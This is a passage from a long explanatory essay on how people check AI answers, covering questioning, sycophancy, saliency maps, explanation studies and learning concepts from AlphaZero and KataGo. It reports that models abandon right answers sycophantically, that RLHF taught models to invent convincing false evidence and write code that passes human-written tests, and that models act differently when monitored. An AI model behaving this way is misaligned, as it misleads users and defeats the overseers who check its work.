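Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve. When they doubted the model's answer, they usually didn't have a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look elsewhere for an answer or postpone the decision.

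### Cross-examination and sycophancy

Chater and Myers also suggest confronting the system by saying, "yesterday you said the opposite". This might expose a real contradiction, but it also reveals what the user thinks. Language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they give users the answers those users seem to want, so a model may abandon a right answer because the user sounds doubtful.

Suppose a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the system backs down on 40% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the user was 70% sure of an answer beforehand, they should be about 74% sure if the system stands by it and 65% sure if the system backs down. At these illustrative rates, neither response should change the user's confidence much, because sycophancy leads the system to abandon many right answers too.

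Sycophancy can also affect the reasons a model gives. *From Plausible to Actionable* lists sycophancy, fabrication and bias among the causes of coherent but misleading explanations. If a user challenges an answer by proposing a different one, the model may adopt the user's answer and give better arguments for it than the user did. Asking for the best case against the original answer, without hinting at a preference, gives the model less of the user's opinion to agree with.

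A model that stands by its answer when challenged isn't necessarily correct either. Jones and colleagues' AI advisors argued for false answers and persuaded many people, so a model that never backs down can mislead a user who judges it by how it responds to challenges, just as a sycophantic one can.

When a chatbot admits a mistake and thoughtfully explains it, the user has little reason to expect it to do better next time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six frontier models could judge writers' ages from their writing. The researchers then revealed the correct answers and asked the models to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only four of 603 sessions. Yet the model that most fluently named the bias behind its mistakes was also the one whose judgements were most biased in that way. The researchers concluded that such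 explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of what produced the judgement.

### When training rewards looking right

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second program learns to imitate the ratings, and training then adjusts the model to score well with that program. The model can score well by giving correct answers or by giving wrong answers that look right to the raters. Earlier research found that raters often approve flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or wordy.

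*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes errors harder to catch. The study used two small models that are long out of date. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choices. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct judgments.

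For the questions, the researchers tried two training signals, one based on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they first watched people check code. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Human judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
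|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the first training signal, people ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The last column is the *f* of Bayes' rule. If people approve 95% of right programs (an assumed figure) and 70% of programs are right, the chance that an approved program was right fell from about 88% before training to about 82% after. People would not have noticed the drop from the experience of checking. They spent 558 seconds on each program after training, compared with 540 before.

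When the untrained model was wrong, its arguments were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves, sometimes defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and avoided the common slips that people looked for first. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

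So training had given wrong answers consistency and good reasons, two of the qualities that Chater and Myers recommend checking for. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its errors misled people far less often, so the problem was mainly what the training had rewarded.

The size of these effects may not carry over to today's models, which are far more capable and are trained differently. The judges also worked under time limits and couldn't question the model. Someone who asked it for the source of its statistics might have caught more errors. But the experiment shows how a probe can stop working. Few wrong programs passed people's simple tests until training rewarded the model for passing similar tests.

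This is a problem for Chater and Myers, who hope for infrastructure that ensures AI systems can justify themselves, respond to criticism and stay consistent. If developers train models directly on those qualities, the models will probably become more pleasant to question, but doing well under questioning may become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### Careless errors and capable systems

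Questioning still works well against careless errors. Users can often expose a wrong sum, an invented reference or a guess presented as fact by asking again, which takes almost no effort. For a system that makes many such errors, *f* may be low enough for passing to be evidence that an answer is correct. The errors that remain are mostly those that questioning can't expose, such as a false belief that is consistent with everything else the system says.

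Chater and Myers argue that people invent reasons too, which is a fair answer to anyone who rejects AI explanations because they are sometimes made up. But questioning works between people partly because they have long experience of how other people go wrong. A manager who questions an employee about a late report knows what an excuse sounds like, while nobody has comparable experience with a new model's errors.

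Chater and Myers concede that a system could be capable enough to pass every check and still be unreliable. Its wrong answers would then pass as often as its right ones, so the user would learn nothing from a pass, as in the first row of the table of probabilities above. Such a system might still deserve a high level of trust because of its record, but questioning it would give no further reason to trust it. Deception would make matters worse, because the system could give its questioner whatever looked best. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

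An organisation could measure how well a probe works by trying it on questions with known answers and counting how many right and wrong answers pass. The precision of this measurement is limited mainly by the number of wrong answers. If a system gets 90 of 100 questions right and three of its ten errors pass, the best estimate of *f* is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. A system that is right 99% of the time would have to answer about 1,000 questions to produce ten errors.

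## What visual explanations do to users' judgement

When a user asks a chatbot for its reasons, the answer comes from the same system the user is trying to check. A visual explanation seems to avoid this problem, because separate software computes it from the model's internal workings. To a doctor, a heatmap that marks the suspicious area of a scan in red looks more like a measurement than an opinion.

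The picture can help the doctor judge the diagnosis only if it is faithful to what produced the output and looks different when the output is wrong. Even a faithful picture may look the same whether the output is right or wrong. For example, a model that mistakes some harmless moles for melanomas may respond to the same kind of dark patch in both, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the patch in both.

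### From pixels to a saliency map

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. For a model that classifies photographs, the simplest kind takes three steps:

1. The software runs the photograph through the model and records the score for one class, such as a species of bird.
2. For each pixel, it calculates how much the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly.
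3. It colours the pixels according to the size of that effect.

If *S* is the score and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value of pixel *i*, the map gives that pixel the value

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

These maps are often noisy, and researchers have devised many alternatives. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative effects as it traces the score back through the network. GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers and so highlights broad regions instead of single pixels. Another method multiplies each pixel's effect by the pixel's value.

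Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized.

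The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training data but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. Adebayo and colleagues note that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

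A map like this can look convincing because it traces the outlines of the object. An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any trained model, produces very similar pictures. Multiplying the weights by the pixel values can also make a map resemble the object. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its result is zero whatever its weight, and the map of a white digit on a black background will look like a digit even if the network is random.

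With that method, people could still make out a bird in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But a statistic that accounted for whether each pixel raised or lowered the score showed no similarity to the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Anyone comparing the maps by eye could have missed the change.

Researchers still use this check on newer models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier called HiT, whose maps changed greatly when the weights were random. This shows that the maps depend on the model, but such maps can still misrepresent it. The paper therefore goes a little too far when it takes the result as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

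### Pictures of what a network has learned

A saliency map concerns a single output. A feature visualisation shows what one unit of a network, such as an artificial neuron, responds to in general. The standard method, which Olah and others described in 2017, works backwards from the unit:

1. The software starts with an image of random noise.
2. It calculates how to alter each pixel so that the unit responds more strongly, and alters the image slightly in that direction.
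3. It repeats this many times, with constraints that make the result easier for people to recognise.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with how the networks handled photographs. They added a small circuit to the image classifier InceptionV1 that could tell photographs from synthetic images. When the input was a photograph, a unit that had responded to feathers still did so. When the input was synthetic, the unit responded to something else, so its visualisation could show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa instead of feathery patterns. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce almost the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

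A company could in principle use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that is a realistic threat. Their findings on an unaltered network matter more to most users. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network finds in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In InceptionV1, the visualisations scored close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

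There is also a mathematical limit to what people can learn from feature visualisations. A feature visualisation approximates the input to which a unit responds most strongly, but knowing a function's highest point reveals little about the rest of it, just as knowing the height of Mont Blanc reveals little about the rest of France. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for any unit in an unknown network, another possible unit has the same maximum and minimum but behaves quite differently in between. Someone who knows only those extremes therefore has no guarantee of predicting even which one the response to a new photograph will be closer to. The proof rules out only a guarantee, so the pictures may still be informative about many real units. The researchers recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a theory about it.

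Newer displays can have similar gaps. Some tools for language models show the passages that most strongly activate a feature the model has learned, but these extreme cases may not represent how the feature responds to ordinary text. Even an accurate diagram of a model's written reasoning can show only the written steps, and AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

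### Similar pictures for right and wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether people can use visual explanations to tell a model's right predictions from its wrong ones. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online. In some, participants saw a photograph of a bird or an everyday object, along with an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

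The studies covered four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches of training images. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the results, assuming that 70% of the model's predictions are right.

| Explanation and photographs | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Chance that a believed prediction is right |
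|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72% | 67% | 72% |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% | 75% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73% | 54% | 76% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66% | 63% | 71% |
| GradCAM, objects | 71% | 55% | 75% |
| BagNet, objects | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Even with the best of these methods, predictions that people believed after seeing the explanation were only six points more likely to be right than the model's other predictions.

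Kim and colleagues attribute people's frequent belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations engender trust. Their studies show that people were poor at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but not that the explanations made them more trusting, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden.

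In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. With GradCAM heatmaps of birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants were also asked which class the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, they identified its prediction 54% of the time, so they could often tell from the heatmaps which class the model favoured but not that it was mistaken.

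Participants' average rating of their own understanding fell after the researchers told them their scores, and several said they had expected to do better. They still valued the explanations. On average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the values that show how strongly each patch matched. This is a reasonable complaint about the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but it has less bearing on the heatmaps. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the full ProtoTree model has 511 decision points, and people in pilot studies found its explanations overwhelming.

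### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see exactly how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added up amounts for either two or eight facts about each apartment, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in almost every case, the same predictions.

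In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

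The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to expose a flaw in the model. The model didn't account for how unusual that combination is, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, even though that figure caused the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

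Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd apartment, and two further experiments support this. When people made their own estimates before they saw the model, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that pointed out the unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. The note helped by drawing attention to the apartment, but it could only have helped people who had some idea how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment should have.

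### Data scientists and damaged data

Professionals have more practice with such displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use visual tools to examine a model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The tools charted how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, contributed to the prediction. The researchers had deliberately put errors in the data. For example, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which put a strange spike in the age chart.

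Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular.

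Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and their ratings of how ready the model was for use did not differ significantly from the other group's. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical charts. This is some evidence that people learn to read such charts, though experienced people may also differ from beginners in other ways.

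Neither part of the research had a group that worked without charts. The four people who noticed the spike might have missed the problem in a table of raw numbers, so the charts may have helped even though most participants used them badly.

### Sliders and warnings

A display that responds to the user might teach more than a fixed picture. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built displays that let people alter a case and watch the AI's prediction change. In two tasks, the AI predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, and participants could use sliders and menus to change the defendant's age, criminal record or other details. In a third, the AI predicted someone's profession from a short biography, and participants could delete words. The researchers randomly assigned each task's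 1,296 participants to different combinations of interactive, fixed and no explanations.

People with interactive displays were more likely to find the AI's help useful in the tasks about defendants, but they didn't make better predictions. They were more likely to fixate on age and race and less likely to identify the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. In a pilot study, one participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do".

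A slider can accurately show that the AI would predict a lower risk for the same defendant at 40, but the user still doesn't know whether age should matter that much or what this defendant will do. Because participants changed the input themselves, the disappointing result can't be blamed on a system that misreports its own behaviour.

Liu and colleagues had also hoped that people would contribute more when the AI faced unfamiliar cases. They trained one of the AIs only on defendants aged 25 or over, and its accuracy fell from 68% on similar defendants to 55% on younger ones. People assisted by the AI did worse than the AI alone on the familiar cases. They did about as well as the AI on the unfamiliar ones, mostly because its accuracy had fallen so much.

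Developers could warn people about a model's weaknesses instead of giving them more to explore. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to assess an AI that looks for skin cancer. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw the AI's estimate of the risk of melanoma, a reliability score for that estimate and a saliency map. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. Before they began, one group saw that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the prediction and the map. Other groups saw only examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

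The warning had a modest and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that saw the warning differed significantly in calibration from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no detectable difference.

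Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. The set of 15 photographs people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, compared with about 3% for the introduction they received. Ventura and colleagues take this as evidence that participants noticed how good the predictions were. Some of the effect may be an artefact, because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the gap between trust and accuracy would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The study measured average trust over a set and had no group without saliency maps, so it can't show whether the maps helped anyone recognise which predictions were wrong.

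### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that many explanations disappoint because most describe how an AI reached its answer, while users need a way to verify that the answer is correct. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes verification easier. The table gives four of their examples.

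| Question | What the AI shows | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does this maze have a way out? | A complete path to the exit | Follow the path |
| Which of three exits has the shortest path? | A path to one exit | Find the shortest paths to the other two |
| Where was Albert Einstein born? | A sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm | Read the sentence |
| Is this film review favourable? | The phrases that most influenced the AI | Read the whole review |

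The last two examples both use highlighted text. In the first, the highlight settles the question. In the second, a film review, the AI highlights an enthusiastic opening and concludes that the review is favourable, but the critic goes on to call the film terrible. The highlight may accurately show what the AI did and still mislead the reader.

Verification can make even a weak AI useful. If an AI is right with probability *b* and the user can always tell when it is, the user accepts its right answers and works out the rest alone. A user who is right with probability *a* when working alone then achieves

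$$P(\text{right}) = b + (1-b)\,a$$

If an AI is right 60% of the time and a user is right 70% of the time, together they are right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time, more often than either alone. This assumes that the AI's errors aren't mostly on questions the user also finds hard.

On this argument, users can also verify an answer without knowing whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI found it. If the path reaches the maze's exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right.

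Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published results on whether people working with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and the team didn't outperform both. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the team succeeded. In the other three, the team succeeded even though the explanation didn't allow verification, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

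The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public. The 21 failures include the apartment experiments and other studies described above, so the review doesn't add independent support to them.

A better test varies how easy it is to check the AI's answers within a single task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations. Explanations that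 were easier to follow reduced this over-reliance more, and people also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

These results support Fok and Weld, and also show that checking an answer must be worth the effort, not just possible. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and catching an error is worth $5 to the user. A check that catches every error is then worth $1 on average. If an explanation cuts the effort of checking from the equivalent of $3 to 50 cents, a sensible user will start to check. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the check is worth 5 cents, and the same user will reasonably stop.

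Mazes are an unusually favourable case, since anyone can follow a line. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that people will use an explanation that makes checking easy. They did not show that anyone can produce such an explanation for a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion, and for many problems probably no one can.

### When no picture can settle the question

When users can't check an output, a picture helps them most by making it checkable. Someone who asks an AI about a contract would gain more from seeing the clause that decides the matter than from a heatmap of influential words. This problem doesn't arise with Carter and Nielsen's font tool, because the designer can see the finished letter.

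Some questions allow no such evidence. For example, nothing in a defendant's file can prove what that person will do over the next two years. A picture may still show that the AI has a bad reason for its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this should be suspicious, but the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch. A heatmap that highlights the lung, however, is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, because many wrong answers also have plausible reasons.

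A picture could also help if people learn which kinds of pictures tend to accompany errors. Fok and Weld mention photographers who know that automatic exposure tends to fail in snow and override it there. They could learn this because they saw the pictures that came out badly. A radiologist might similarly learn that heatmaps of a certain shape often accompany false alarms, but only by finding out which alarms were false.

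The experiments on heatmaps, visible workings and sliders gave people little chance to learn such cues. In HIVE, the average session lasted between 7 and 14 minutes. The apartment experiments offered at most ten practice cases with known prices, and Liu and colleagues' training phase had at most six cases. These studies are good evidence that people who are new to visual explanations read them poorly. They leave open whether months of practice with known outcomes would help, or whether visual practice could teach people a new concept for judging the answers themselves.

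A hospital could test the first possibility using old scans whose diagnoses are now certain. One group of doctors would practise with heatmaps and another without, and both would be told the correct diagnoses. The hospital would then compare how many of the AI's errors each group catches on new scans. The group without heatmaps is needed because doctors may improve just from learning the correct diagnoses.

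Without such evidence, a user facing an uncheckable answer should rely mainly on the AI's record with similar questions. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by what a person could have known at the time. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, following the AI is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. A heatmap should change that decision only if similar heatmaps have been associated with errors before. Several of the experiments that Fok and Weld review found that people trusted an AI more because it came with an explanation, in one experiment regardless of the explanation's quality. A developer who adds an untested visual explanation to uncheckable answers may therefore make users more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

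## Learning a machine's concepts well enough to judge its answers

Instead of relying on an AI's record, people might learn the concepts behind its answers and so become able to check them. Teaching people a machine's concept takes four steps:

1. Find a concept that the machine uses and people don't.
2. Choose examples that show it.
3. Let people practise on the examples.
4. Test them on new cases with known answers.

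Without the last step, nobody can distinguish a person who has understood the concept from one who has memorised the examples.

### A search for new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took all four steps with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

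The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in its training. For each one, they recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers *z*, along the line of play that AlphaZero chose and along a line that it rejected. They then looked for a non-zero set of weights *v* that gave the chosen line at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step *t*:

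$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \ge v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, so that *v* picks out something specific. The result is a quantity that AlphaZero's plan tends to increase, such as how active its pieces are. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids. If the quantity is new to people, the researchers have no name for it, only the weights and a collection of positions where the same inequality holds.

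Many of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. A concept passed only if the student did better on this test than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

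The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the patterns of network activity that human games produce, and from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This filter removed another 27.1%, and fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

### Four grandmasters learn from examples

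Schut and colleagues then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. The players saw no description of the concepts and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. They then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

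| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still had the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

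Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The player may therefore have learned something that nobody can yet put into words, like the nurses who recognised infections before they could explain how. But the players analysed each position at length, so the experiment tested careful judgement more than quick intuition.

The evidence for learning is encouraging but limited. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation across 13 concepts with these gains and losses gives at least 0.3. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

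The study also doesn't show that players learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have shown whether this happened. The researchers made that comparison for the AI student but not for the grandmasters.

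### Go players after AlphaGo

Much more data is available for Go, a board game in which human professionals were the strongest players until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Strong programs soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

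The researchers graded each move with KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. If KataGo gives its own best move a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move a 52% chance, the professional's move loses three points and scores 97 out of 100. They needed this measure because professionals mostly play one another. Each game has one winner however well both sides play, so results alone can't show that everyone has improved.

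Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also made new moves, ones that departed from all previously recorded games, earlier than before. New moves used to score about 0.61 points lower than other moves. After superhuman programs appeared, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, which would not help them judge an unfamiliar one. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

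- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position with no precedent. Those moves had improved too.
- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred play, when a memorised sequence would be no use. The replies had also improved.

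Players probably did some copying as well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a similar program much more often since 2017, and suggests that players copy the programs' solutions and keep using them. But copying alone doesn't easily explain better moves in new positions.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new programs caused the rise after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps answer this. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

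In the same paper, Bilalić and colleagues found no comparable jump in chess. They analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect so far from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top player, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player" in style. Players can easily notice a change in their style, but such a change doesn't necessarily improve their moves. One likely reason for the contrast with Go is that chess players had already spent about two decades learning from engines at least as strong as they were.

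### From a saliency score to a theorem

Mathematicians have used a network's internals to discover something they could then prove. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) studies knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Some of the numbers that describe a knot come from geometry, while others, such as its signature, come from algebra. The researchers suspected an undiscovered link between them.

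Researchers trained a small network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right 78% of the time on new knots, compared with 25% for a simple baseline, so the signature and the geometry were probably linked. They then calculated how sensitive the network was to each measurement, using much the same gradient method that produces saliency maps, and three measurements stood out. A second network given only those three did just as well, which confirmed that the sensitivity calculation had identified the right ones.

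The mathematicians combined the three numbers, which describe two complex quantities *λ* and *μ*, into a new one with a geometric meaning. They called it the natural slope, and found that it was roughly twice the signature *σ*:

$$\text{slope} = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu) \approx 2\sigma$$

They first conjectured that the difference between 2*σ* and the slope could never exceed a limit that depended only on the knot's volume. Several large datasets, with about 2.7 million knots between them, supported this. The researchers then built about 36,000 unusual knots specifically to test the conjecture, and some of them broke it. They revised the limit to include another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius, and proved that for some constant *c* every knot of the kind they studied satisfies

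$$\lvert 2\sigma - \text{slope} \rvert \le c \cdot \text{volume} \cdot (\text{injectivity radius})^{-3}$$

Anyone who had formed an intuition from the first 2.7 million knots would have believed something false despite extensive experience. The deliberate search for counterexamples exposed the mistake, and the proof showed that the revised claim was right. Once they had the proof, the mathematicians did not need to trust the network, which was still wrong about 22% of the time. This is close to what microscope AI is meant to achieve, though on a small scale.

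In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) divides the knot project into 11 steps and finds that only two used machine learning. By his account, the network showed that a pattern existed and identified the three numbers that mattered, and ordinary statistics would probably have done the same. The mathematicians supplied the slope, the conjectures and the proof. Davis objects to the phrase "guiding intuition" because grasping an idea intuitively means making sense of it in familiar terms, such as space or motion. Knowing that three measurements predict a fourth 78% of the time doesn't give a mathematician that kind of understanding.

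Davis sees a larger role for AI in the team's other result, which concerned symmetry. The network took in graphs with up to 362,880 points, too large for anyone to develop a feel for. When the team analyzed which parts of the graphs most affected its predictions, they found a type of connection that the mathematicians had not expected to matter. This led them to a formula, which they proved. In *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity*, published in The Conversation, one of the mathematicians calls recent AI techniques essential to both discoveries.

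The network helped experts decide where to look, but Davis is right that it didn't give them a ready-made intuition. They developed their understanding by working on what they found. The saliency scores were more useful here than heatmaps were to the participants in HIVE, because the mathematicians could test the ideas they got from the scores by retraining the network, searching for exceptions and attempting a proof.

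### Judging distances in four dimensions

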